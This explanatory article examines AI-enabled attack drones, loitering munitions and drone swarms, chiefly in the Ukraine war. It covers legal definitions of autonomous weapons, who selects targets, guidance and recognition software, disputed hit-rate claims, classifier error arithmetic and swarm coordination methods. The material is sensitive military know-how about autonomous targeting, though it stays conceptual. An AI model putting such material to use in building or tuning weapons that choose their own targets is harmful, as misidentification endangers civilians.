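# AI-enabled drone swarms and autonomous explosive devices: who decides on the battlefield

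## What are drone swarms and autonomous explosive devices?

A drone is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody on board. A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another, for example when one finds something or crashes. Fifty drones launched at the same hour are not a swarm if each has its own pilot or fixed route. "Autonomous explosive device" is a looser, unofficial term for any explosive device, flying or not, whose own sensors or software determine when it detonates or what it strikes. The term includes buried mines as well as the newest attack drones.

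For decades, armed forces have used weapons that fire without a person's approval, mostly for narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. The war in Ukraine made small attack drones cheap and common, and gave soldiers on both sides strong reasons to hand parts of an attack to software.

### The weapons

The first-person-view (FPV) drone is the most familiar type. It is small and cheap, and its pilot, usually wearing goggles, steers by live video from its camera. When the drone carries an explosive charge, the pilot can fly it straight into the target. Ukrainian crews also use FPV drones as bombers, scouts and radio relays, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

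A one-way attack drone does not return from its attack. Strictly, the term includes an FPV drone carrying an explosive charge, but people mostly use it for larger drones that fly long distances to coordinates entered before launch. Nobody steers these larger drones in flight, but a person chose the target location.

A loitering munition waits over an area until a target appears, then destroys itself in the attack. The term describes how the weapon flies and does not specify who picks the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their emissions and attacks them without an operator choosing a particular radar. Operators flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 themselves and gave up control only for the final dive. Both examples come from *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security,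 an online journal of law and security policy.

Ground robots run on wheels or tracks and carry machine guns, supplies or explosives. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS points out that people were operating these machines by remote control. A mine, by contrast, does not move and may contain no computer, but nobody is operating it when a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off.

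Armies used remote-controlled weapons before they used computers on the battlefield. In the Second World War, German soldiers used a cable to steer the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosives, towards tanks and bunkers. From the late 1950s, the United States ran its continental air defence through a computer system called SAGE, which combined radar reports into aircraft tracks and showed operators which defences could intercept. According to CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, SAGE could later send updates to the weapons with no person in between. The Harpy came a generation later. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and by 2024 Ukraine alone was building nearly two million drones a year.

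### What makes a weapon autonomous

Engineers commonly distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated system follows steps a programmer set, as an autopilot does when it holds a heading. An autonomous system can work out how to reach a goal in surroundings that nobody fully predicted, with little or no supervision. CSIS found no systems on the Ukrainian battlefield that were autonomous by this standard, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. That finding is now dated, as Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that from February 2025 could reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

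Everyday use of the word "autonomous" is even looser. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often call a drone autonomous if it is unmanned or has some help navigating. A news report of an "autonomous drone" may therefore describe one that holds its own course while a person makes all the targeting decisions.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". "Engage" and "apply force" both mean attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human operator" in the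 Pentagon's 2012 directive became "operator" in the 2023 version, but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how weapons that fit the Red Cross definition work. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and a match with a general "target profile" triggers the attack. The profile might be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

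Neither definition depends on how intelligent a weapon is or whether it flies without a pilot. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself, but fires only at a tank that an officer has picked out, is not an autonomous weapon under either definition. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined. The Pentagon classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous, because it attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The ICRC does count a mine, which doesn't move, as an "unsophisticated" autonomous weapon.

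The two texts also differ on mines. The US directive does not apply to them, although its definition, read by itself, would cover them. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat the American and Red Cross wordings as a single "standard view" and argue that it is too broad. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a loose reading of "engage", even a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. They also criticise the stricter alternatives. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. The broad definition is more useful for asking who chooses the target, even though it covers some odd cases, because a weapon can take that choice away from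 people without understanding anything.

Whether the operator or the software selects the target depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon against that formation has therefore made the selection, while one who sends it against any tank of a certain model has left the selection to software. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

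Diplomats have been drawing the same line. A group of government experts discusses these weapons under the CCW, a UN treaty framework on conventional weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, keeps a weapon within the definition even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, its chair put a further understanding on record, according to an automatic UN transcript. A system counts as autonomous if people name a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The chair added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

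However, a weapon that can act alone may not be used that way. The American company Anduril sells the Altius, a drone that it says can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. In a 2023 interview cited by *Just Security*, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each attack. *Just Security* concludes that the decision to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. Under the chair's test, the Altius might count as autonomous however cautiously its owners use it. Under the US directive, a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous from the special approval procedure for autonomous weapons only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to select targets alone.

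### One attack, step by step

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to checking the result of the attack. American manuals usually list six: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A typical attack with a piloted FPV drone goes as follows, though crews differ in the details.

A soldier watching video from a reconnaissance drone notices a truck under some trees. He zooms in, compares it with what he knows about the units nearby, concludes that it belongs to the enemy and marks its position on a shared digital map. The reconnaissance drone stays overhead in case the truck moves. An officer looks at the same video, decides whether the truck is a lawful target and worth a drone, considers who else is close by, and passes the job to an FPV crew. The crew's pilot flies a drone to the marked position and has to find the truck again, from a lower angle and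 often through a worse camera. The pilot can turn away if an ambulance is there instead. Otherwise, the pilot steers the drone into the truck and the charge explodes. This ends the FPV video, so the crew relies on the reconnaissance drone to see whether the truck is burning and launches a second FPV drone if it isn't.

People made several separate judgements: that the object was an enemy truck, that it was right to attack it, that the truck in the pilot's goggles was the one on the map, and that nothing had changed in the last seconds. Software can take these over one at a time. If the pilot marks the truck on the screen and software steers the final stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance, the pilot has still chosen the target and given up only the final check that nothing has changed. If the crew instead sends the drone to an area with software that recognises trucks and attacks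 the first one it finds, no person has chosen that truck, and the drone is an autonomous weapon on either definition, even though the two flights could look identical from outside.

People often describe human control over a weapon in terms of a "loop." With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks without approval, but a person can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Those supervised weapons are still autonomous under the US definition, which assurances about human oversight tend to omit.

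Usage of these terms varies. CSIS uses "human-in-the-loop" for a Ukrainian practice in which operators can override autonomous functions, though by the stricter usage this sounds more like "human-on-the-loop". US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without public disclosure, has its own wording. A Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the new text as contrasting systems in which "a human initiates actions" with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When an official promises a human in the loop, it is therefore worth checking whether that person must approve an action or can only veto it.

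A supervisor also needs a working radio link to stop a drone. If the link fails mid-flight, a weapon with a human on the loop may become one that nobody controls, unless its designers have made it break off when contact is lost.

### Why autonomy spread

Drones in Ukraine routinely lose contact with their pilots. An ordinary FPV drone receives commands and sends back video by radio, and a jammer disrupts both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal, and close to any jammers protecting the target. Other jammers block satellite navigation, so a drone that has lost contact with its pilot may also be unable to determine its position.

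Onboard software gets around this because the drone needs no radio link during the final stretch. CSIS estimates that around 10 to 20 percent of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it, and reports that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. An improvement is easy to believe, but its exact size is less certain. Many of the people CSIS interviewed make or buy the equipment, and a strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. CSIS also describes a three- to fourfold improvement, while its own percentages allow anything from three and a half times to eight.

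An army can avoid jamming without removing the pilot. Both armies also fly FPV drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot disrupt, so the pilot stays in control throughout the flight. But the fibre limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, and these drones still need pilots, who are in short supply.

Good FPV pilots need many hours of practice, and Ukraine is fighting a much larger army. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that their central goal is to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines. Autonomous functions help because a soldier can learn to use a drone equipped with them in thirty minutes to a day. Fatigue and fear also affect an operator's aim less, because software does the most delicate part of the flying. American planners cite speed instead, warning in the revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, that the pace of future war may require completely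 autonomous systems.

Cheap computing made this technology possible on cheap drones. Ukrainian companies train small image-recognition models on small sets of data, often starting from free, open-source software, and run them on an inexpensive chip aboard the drone. They sell this as a module that fits many kinds of drone and can be retrained when the enemy changes camouflage. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the number the country built that year. The software on such drones mostly helped with navigation, recognition and the last stretch of flight, while people still chose the targets.

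## How does a cheap drone find and hit a target without a pilot?

A drone that attacks without a pilot needs software to work out its position, detect objects, classify them, follow one and steer into it. Manufacturers build these functions separately, and many drones have only one or two, with a person doing the rest. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that its forces already use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in strikes. The ministry wants every front-line drone to carry such software.

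### Navigating without satellites

When jammers drown out the satellite signal, a drone can navigate with a camera pointed at the ground. The software compares the terrain and landmarks in the picture with maps the crew loaded before the flight to work out the drone's position. Between matches, it can estimate the drone's movement from how the ground shifts from one video frame to the next, a technique called visual odometry. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts until the drone finds another landmark.

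Both methods need recognisable features on the ground. Fog hides them, fresh snow and open water offer few, and heavy shelling can make an old map wrong. Flying higher can also leave the cameras with too few features to pick out. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that, for this reason, its visual navigation at first worked only below 30 metres. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

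A cruder way to cross a jammed zone is to fly straight through it. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the pilot takes over again on the other side. Ukraine's long-range drones fly far more elaborate routes, usually with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

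A drone that navigates by itself may still need a person to carry out the attack. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route autonomously. But when CSIS published its study in March 2025, operators still flew most of the final approach by hand, after reading a 15- to 20-page plan for that target.

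### Detecting and classifying

On small drones, one neural network usually handles both detection, which means finding an object, and classification, which means sorting it into a category. A neural network is a program that its makers adjust on many labelled pictures until its answers match the labels. It processes video frame by frame, draws a box around each object, and gives the object a category and a confidence score, as the Swedish software company Scaleout describes in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The score roughly reflects how closely the object resembles the training pictures for that category, not the probability that it is a lawful target.

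The classifier's categories are kinds of object. CSIS lists those used by ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on for attack drones: infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. An army truck carrying shells can be the same model as a farmer's truck carrying grain, and "infantry" includes surrendering soldiers. Even a correct classification therefore doesn't establish whether the target should be attacked.

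It can also get the category wrong or miss the object. Smoke, fog, rain and darkness remove detail from the picture, and towns contain many objects that partly hide or resemble the target. Scaleout reports that heavy fog and low-contrast, snow-covered ground challenged its models in a winter demonstration.

Decoys can fool the software even when the picture is clear, because an inflatable tank has the shape of a tank. In its summary, CSIS credits AI with countering decoys that deceive the human eye, but in the body of the study it lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both could be true at different times, because engineers retrain the software on pictures of a known decoy and the enemy then builds a different one.

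Software also does badly in surroundings unlike its training images. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* quotes Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, as saying that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city. The confidence score may not fall when this happens, because a network can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training images.

Ukraine addresses this problem by constantly supplying new pictures. Its defence ministry lets companies train models on 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. According to CSIS, the team behind this data tests models on a separate set of pictures, which can include a tank in different colours, under a net or half hidden in a bush. The team also found that several small models, each for a narrow task, did better on drone footage than one large model.

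### Tracking and steering

Tracking software takes the box around an object in one video frame and finds the same object in the next. It can do this without identifying the object. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described drones that could store an image of a target and stay locked on while it moved, but could not tell targets apart on their own. Steering software then turns the target's position in the picture into flight commands, correcting the drone's course many times a second.

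The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, can fly itself to a target that a pilot has selected. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test that its reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. An employee drove a car along a dirt road while a pilot flew the drone towards it. The pilot selected the car, and a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

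The software takes over for about the last 500 metres. The New York Times put the distance at roughly 400 yards (about 370 metres), according to DroneXL (2026). Both distances exceed the 200 to 300 metre radius that CSIS says portable jammers protect around valuable equipment. The pilot can therefore lock on from outside that zone, and the drone can still reach the target if the link fails inside it. According to The Gaze, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and that there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the guidance software.

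A tracker fails when something such as trees or smoke hides the target, and it may then start following something else in the same part of the picture. Scaleout's software stores the target's last known position, flies the drone there and searches again. It resumes the attack once it finds the target with enough confidence, so a short interruption doesn't end the mission. But if a similar vehicle has meanwhile driven into the same spot, the software may attack the wrong one.

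Steering errors are usually less serious. The VGI-9 can follow vehicles at up to 80 kilometres an hour but does not reliably hit the weakest part of a tank, though a pilot who still has a link can steer the drone towards it. Changes on the ground during the approach are a bigger problem. At 20 metres a second, roughly the speed Scaleout gives for its own drone, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres, and without video nobody can check what has changed in that time.

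### Three grades of human choice

Who picks the target depends on what a person has already decided when the software takes over, not on any one of these functions alone. There are three main possibilities.

| Grade | What a person chooses | What the software chooses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated object | The individual object to attack | How to follow and reach it | TFL-1, VGI-9 |
| Area and category | Where to search and for what kind of object | Which object to attack, and when | Swedish test drone of 2026 |
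| No set limit | Only whether to launch | Where to search, what counts as a target, which object to attack | None clearly documented |

When a person has designated the object, the drone falls outside both the American and the Red Cross definitions of an autonomous weapon, even though it finishes the attack alone. The boundary is less firm than the table suggests, because the software may have to find the chosen object a second time. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia uses. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*, an operator selects a target on a live display and orders the attack, and the interceptor then flies there, recognises the Shahed and homes in. If two Shaheds are flying close together,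 it may hit the other one. That hardly matters, but the same mistake between two trucks on a road could matter a great deal.

In the Swedish test, the drone chose its own target within an area and category set by people. BAE Systems Bofors, an arms manufacturer, demonstrated a low-cost loitering munition running Scaleout's software in January 2026. After someone pressed a button to start it, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio contact, though a pilot stood by in case something went wrong. People had set the limits of the mission beforehand, including the kind of vehicle to attack, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target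 and struck it* (Amir, 2026) mentions a human-drawn map. Tom's Hardware knew of no official NATO order or use in combat.

Scaleout described such a ranking in its account of what seems to have been a separate winter demonstration. The software scores every detected object with a weighted formula and passes the highest-scoring one to the navigation and steering software. If an object with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. People set the priorities before the flight, so the attack still involves human judgement, but only about kinds of vehicle, such as radar vehicles compared with command vehicles.

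A Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had the same kind of instructions, an area to search and a type of target it had been trained to recognize, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

A weapon with no set limit is harder to find, partly because every drone has a finite range and every classifier has learned some list of categories. The realistic version is a weapon whose limits exclude very little, such as one that may attack any "vehicle" within 50 kilometres. Russia's V2U reportedly selects its own targets, but that alone does not show how tightly its operators limit it.

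A drone may need no new hardware to move from one grade to the next. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that follows a designated target and one that chooses its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. The Fourth Law has told CSIS that its present guidance is the first of five steps and that automatic targeting is the third. The company hopes that pilots will eventually just launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that today's products are "just sort of calculators", very different from the AI in data centres. He also thinks it "not unthinkable" that drones will some day designate targets themselves.

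### Why a good classifier can be wrong half the time

Once software picks the target, its mistakes become attacks on the wrong objects. The number of mistakes depends on more than the software's quality, as an invented example can illustrate.

Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 50 are military. Software that recognises 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones would flag 45 military objects and about 48 civilian ones. If a drone comes across these objects in random order and attacks the first one it flags, it is about as likely to attack a civilian object as a military one.

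The software's maker could still truthfully advertise it as almost 95 percent accurate, since it sorts about 947 of the 1,000 objects correctly. Most of those successes are civilian vehicles that it rightly ignores. The figure that matters for an attack is a different one, the share of locks that are correct:

correct share = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of objects that are military, r is the share of military objects the software recognises, and f is the share of civilian objects it wrongly flags. In the example this gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 percent.

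Engineers can make the software more cautious by requiring a higher confidence score before it locks on. If it then mistakes only 1 percent of civilian objects for military ones but recognises only 70 percent of military vehicles, it makes 35 correct locks and about ten wrong ones. The share of locks that are wrong falls to roughly a fifth, but the software misses 15 military vehicles instead of five. A commander who badly wants the target hit therefore has a reason to accept a lower required score.

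The choice of area can matter even more. On a stretch of front where half of the 1,000 objects are military, the original software makes 450 correct locks and 25 wrong ones, so about one lock in 19 is wrong. In a town where only five of the 1,000 objects are military vehicles, more than nine locks in ten are wrong. If the last military vehicle leaves before the drone arrives, every lock is wrong, however good the software is. A person who sets an area and a category is therefore also guessing what will be in that area when the drone arrives.

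A real drone has an advantage over this example because it can combine many frames of the same object, which removes random errors. This helps much less when an object consistently looks like a target. A tractor with a long boom, for example, might look like a gun from every angle the drone sees. Human pilots also mistake one vehicle for another, often on poor video, so a fair comparison would need their error rates too.

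Published figures rarely allow the calculation. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that its software for analysing reconnaissance video finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment on screen, but gives no figure for false alarms. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles, but CSIS does not specify whether that is a percentage of alarms or of harmless sounds. If it is a percentage of harmless sounds, false alarms could still outnumber real ones.

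### Do guided drones really hit more often?

The widely repeated claim that AI guidance raises these drones' hit rate from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent appears to combine an official's estimate of current results with his forecast. It appears to come from a summer 2024 Reuters report, which the Kyiv Post carried. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their target 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 percent.

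Nover, in GZERO Media later that year, still presented it as a prediction. CSIS described a similar range, 70 to 80 percent, as already achieved, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated that range, but the CSIS study does not present a controlled comparison.

The baseline hit rate is as uncertain as the rate with autonomous guidance. Operators also told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. DroneXL cites a New York Times report that jamming makes about 90 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach the target, which would leave a hit rate of at most about 10 percent. An 80 percent hit rate is eight times a baseline of 10 percent but only 1.6 times a baseline of 50 percent, so a seller can advertise very different improvements for the same product depending on which baseline it uses.

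The Fourth Law's own figures vary accordingly. In a comment that Litnarovych reported for UNITED24 Media, the company claimed that strikes had become two to four times more effective, while Hindustan Times gives its claim as two to five times. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade that showed a rise from 20 to 80 percent. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports ten hits in ten launches in an early trial. That result isn't conclusive, because a drone with a true hit rate of 75 percent would hit ten out of ten about one time in eighteen, and a trial may be much easier than combat.

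The HX-2, an attack drone with onboard AI made by the German company Helsing, had a lower hit rate in combat. It hit its target in five of 14 cases, or 36 percent, according to a Ukrainian document obtained by the newspaper Welt and reported in Militarnyi's *WELT*. The problems included unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets, and Russian air defence was mostly not the cause. Fourteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 61 percent. Still, the result shows that onboard AI does not by itself bring a drone's hit rate to 80 percent.

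In September 2026 the Ukrainian government ran what it called the first large test of automatic guidance under a single scenario. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies took part. Each had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed and received recommendations for procurement.

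The ministry adds that a human still makes the decision to strike, while LB.ua (2026) writes that the drone had to acquire the vehicle "independently", so it is unclear whether the pilots marked the vehicle or the software found it. This matters little on a test range with one obvious target, but on a road with traffic, software that finds its own target could pick any vehicle of the right type rather than the one a pilot chose.

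The test is better evidence than a company's brochure because every firm faced the same task and the criteria are public. But a drone needed only two hits in three attempts to pass, so a pass doesn't establish its hit rate. If the attempts are independent, a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, and one that hits 80 percent of the time passes about nine times in ten. The ministry was also testing products it wanted to buy quickly, and its description mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles.

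It also claimed in its announcement that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That figure is a count of hits, not a success rate, so Ukraine could have reached it by launching ten times as many guided drones. Such drones had certainly become more common. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

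No one appears to have published an independent measurement of the rise to 80 percent. Such a measurement would have to compare guided and unguided drones with similar pilots, targets and jamming, and count every launch, including drones that crashed before locking on. Guidance probably helps, but the reported hit rates measure only whether a drone reached its target, so they would be just as high if some of those targets were the wrong ones.

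## How do many drones act as one?

An army can make up for a poor hit rate by launching more drones. If ten drones each have a one-in-ten chance of hitting a truck, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one hits it is about 65 percent. The drones don't need to share information to achieve this, and a group launched together this way is called a salvo. Drones in a swarm do share information, so once one had destroyed the truck, the others could go elsewhere.

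Experts disagree about how many drones make a swarm. According to *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), some would accept two, while others want at least 40. But the number of drones is a poor measure of coordination. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, Intel flew a then-record 1,218 drones in a light show, but an outside computer commanded each one, so none made any decisions.

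*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) uses a stricter definition that excludes even drones that follow a leader. Bates and Quick said in August 2025 that they had seen no evidence of true swarming anywhere. They imagine a battle between two groups of 500 drones. Each Blue drone attacks a nearby enemy, while the Red drones share a picture of the battle and assign themselves one target each. If the Blue drones picked targets at random, about 184 Red drones would have no attacker and many others would have several. The distinction is useful, but Bates runs a company that licenses software for this kind of coordination. Ukrainian forces have also used coordinating software from a company called Swarmer in combat, so whether true swarming has occurred depends on how strictly one defines a swarm.

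Demonstrations are often hard to classify because "coordinated" could mean that the drones divided the work among themselves, or just that they followed timed routes. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports coordinated drone strikes in a live-fire event. *Армията на САЩ показа как може да изстрелва рояци от дронове (видео)* (Dir.bg, 2026), a Bulgarian news report, says a ground robot launched a group of drones that carried out a coordinated autonomous attack on a designated target. Larger aircraft are at an early stage too. Uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters first flew in formation under the control of shared software in 2026, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

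### Four ways to coordinate a group

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four designs for coordinating a swarm. They differ in how much they rely on radio and how well they cope with losses, such as when one of ten drones searching a valley crashes.

With a central controller, every drone reports what it finds to one computer, which gives each drone its own instructions. UNIDIR compares this to air traffic control, except that in a swarm the controller is one of the drones. Because the controller has all the information, it can quickly produce a good plan. But the reports and instructions all travel by radio, so this design needs the most radio capacity. If an ordinary drone crashes, the controller gives its part of the valley to another. If the controller crashes or a jammer cuts it off, the search stops, unless the engineers have named a successor, such as the drone with the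 lowest tail number or the one flying highest. Only drones equipped to lead can take over.

A group can instead have several leaders, each directing a few followers. In the simplest version, the followers hold a position relative to their leader, but a leader can also give them separate tasks. Each follower needs a link only to its own leader or to a neighbour that passes messages on, and losing a leader disrupts only that leader's followers. However, instructions take longer to pass down through the layers as the group grows. An expert interviewed by UNIDIR thought the design worked best in small groups.

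In the third design, the drones exchange messages until they agree on a plan, by voting or by a kind of auction. This works over a weaker link, since a vote or a bid takes far less data than video. Reaching agreement may require several rounds, which takes time. When a drone crashes, the others stop receiving its messages and divide up its part of the valley.

Jamming can also split the swarm in two. Each part may assume the other is lost and make its own plan, so both send a drone to the same place. The same problem occurs in data centres, where a common solution is to let a group act only while more than half of all the members are in contact. The smaller part then has to wait. A commander who bought the swarm to keep attacking under jamming might not want that rule.

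The last design needs no messages. Each drone follows a few rules about what it observes nearby, and the group's behaviour emerges from those reactions, as in a school of fish. Animals can also coordinate through traces they leave in their surroundings, as termites do when they build a nest. Scharre points out that jamming can't disrupt communication between drones that only watch each other, although smoke or darkness might. If one drone crashes, its neighbours react to the gap. But the people who launch the swarm lose much of their ability to predict what each drone will do.

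Real systems can mix these designs. Drones might agree on a shared map by exchanging messages but follow a leader along the route. Scharre's ideal swarm would use a good radio link when available and otherwise rely on local decisions. Linking every drone to every other is rarely practical in a large group, since ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. *Designing for Doctrine*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, warns that constant data exchange can leave aircraft too dependent on it.

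### Flocking

The best-known example of local rules comes from computer animation. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds published a way to animate a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path. Each simulated bird, which he called a "boid", follows three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the average speed and direction of nearby birds.
- Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the nearby group.

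At each step, the program works out the push from each rule and adds them together:

change in velocity = (a × separation) + (b × alignment) + (c × cohesion)

The weights a, b and c set how strongly each rule counts. The flock scatters if cohesion is too weak, and the birds collide if separation is too weak. With suitable weights, the birds turn together, split around an obstacle and rejoin, although the program has no rule for the flock as a whole.

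Drones can use similar rules to fly close together without a pilot for each one. A person can steer the whole group by adding another pull, such as one towards a point on the map. Scharre suggests a version modelled on ants' scent trails, in which an operator marks targets as attractive and threats as repellent on a digital map.

This changes what people approve before a flight. In 2016 an American combat aircraft released 103 tiny Perdix drones, which worked out their own paths as they flew. UNIDIR reports that when the US Air Force began testing them, officials asked for a flight plan for each drone. The paths couldn't be known in advance, so planners instead had to approve a "box" of airspace where the drones were allowed to fly.

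### Sharing out tasks

Flocking keeps drones together but doesn't determine which drone does what. A group with several tasks has to match them to its members, and the obvious match can be a poor one. Suppose two drones, A and B, can each do one of two tasks, with these chances of success:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Drone B | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If A takes task 1, which it does best, B has to take task 2, and the expected number of successes is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If they swap, it is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. A is better than B at both tasks, but A's chance of success is only 0.2 lower on task 2 than on task 1, while B's is 0.5 lower.

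A central controller could compare the two totals directly. With more drones and tasks, checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten of each can be matched in more than 3.6 million ways, so software uses quicker methods. One is an auction, which the drones can run among themselves by exchanging short messages.

The simplest auction gives task 1 to whichever drone has the better chance of completing it. A wins, and the total is only 1.0. A better auction gives each task a price, which starts at zero and is only a number in the drones' messages. Each drone bids for the task with the highest chance of success minus price. Both drones first bid for task 1, so its price rises. Once the price passes 0.2, task 2 becomes the better option for A, while B would keep bidding for task 1 up to a price of 0.5. A switches to task 2, and the total rises to 1.3 without either drone comparing the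 two plans. If B then crashes, A no longer has a rival for task 1 and takes it.

Suppose task 1 is an attack on a vehicle with civilians standing near it. The numbers in the table stay the same, because the people nearby don't make the vehicle any harder to hit. The auction therefore still sends B. If somebody rules out task 1, the best remaining plan is to send A to task 2 and hold B back, for an expected total of 0.6. The software can produce this plan despite the lower total, but the civilians affect its output only if a person has written a rule about them.

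A programmer might subtract a penalty from the score of any task that endangers civilians instead of banning the task. With a penalty of 0.3, the swapped plan scores 1.0, which is still more than 0.6, so B attacks. The attack stops only if the penalty is greater than 0.7. Someone has to choose the penalty, probably long before the flight and without knowing who will be near which vehicle. A ban avoids this trade-off, but it works only if a person or a sensor notices the civilians and the information reaches B, which jamming might prevent.

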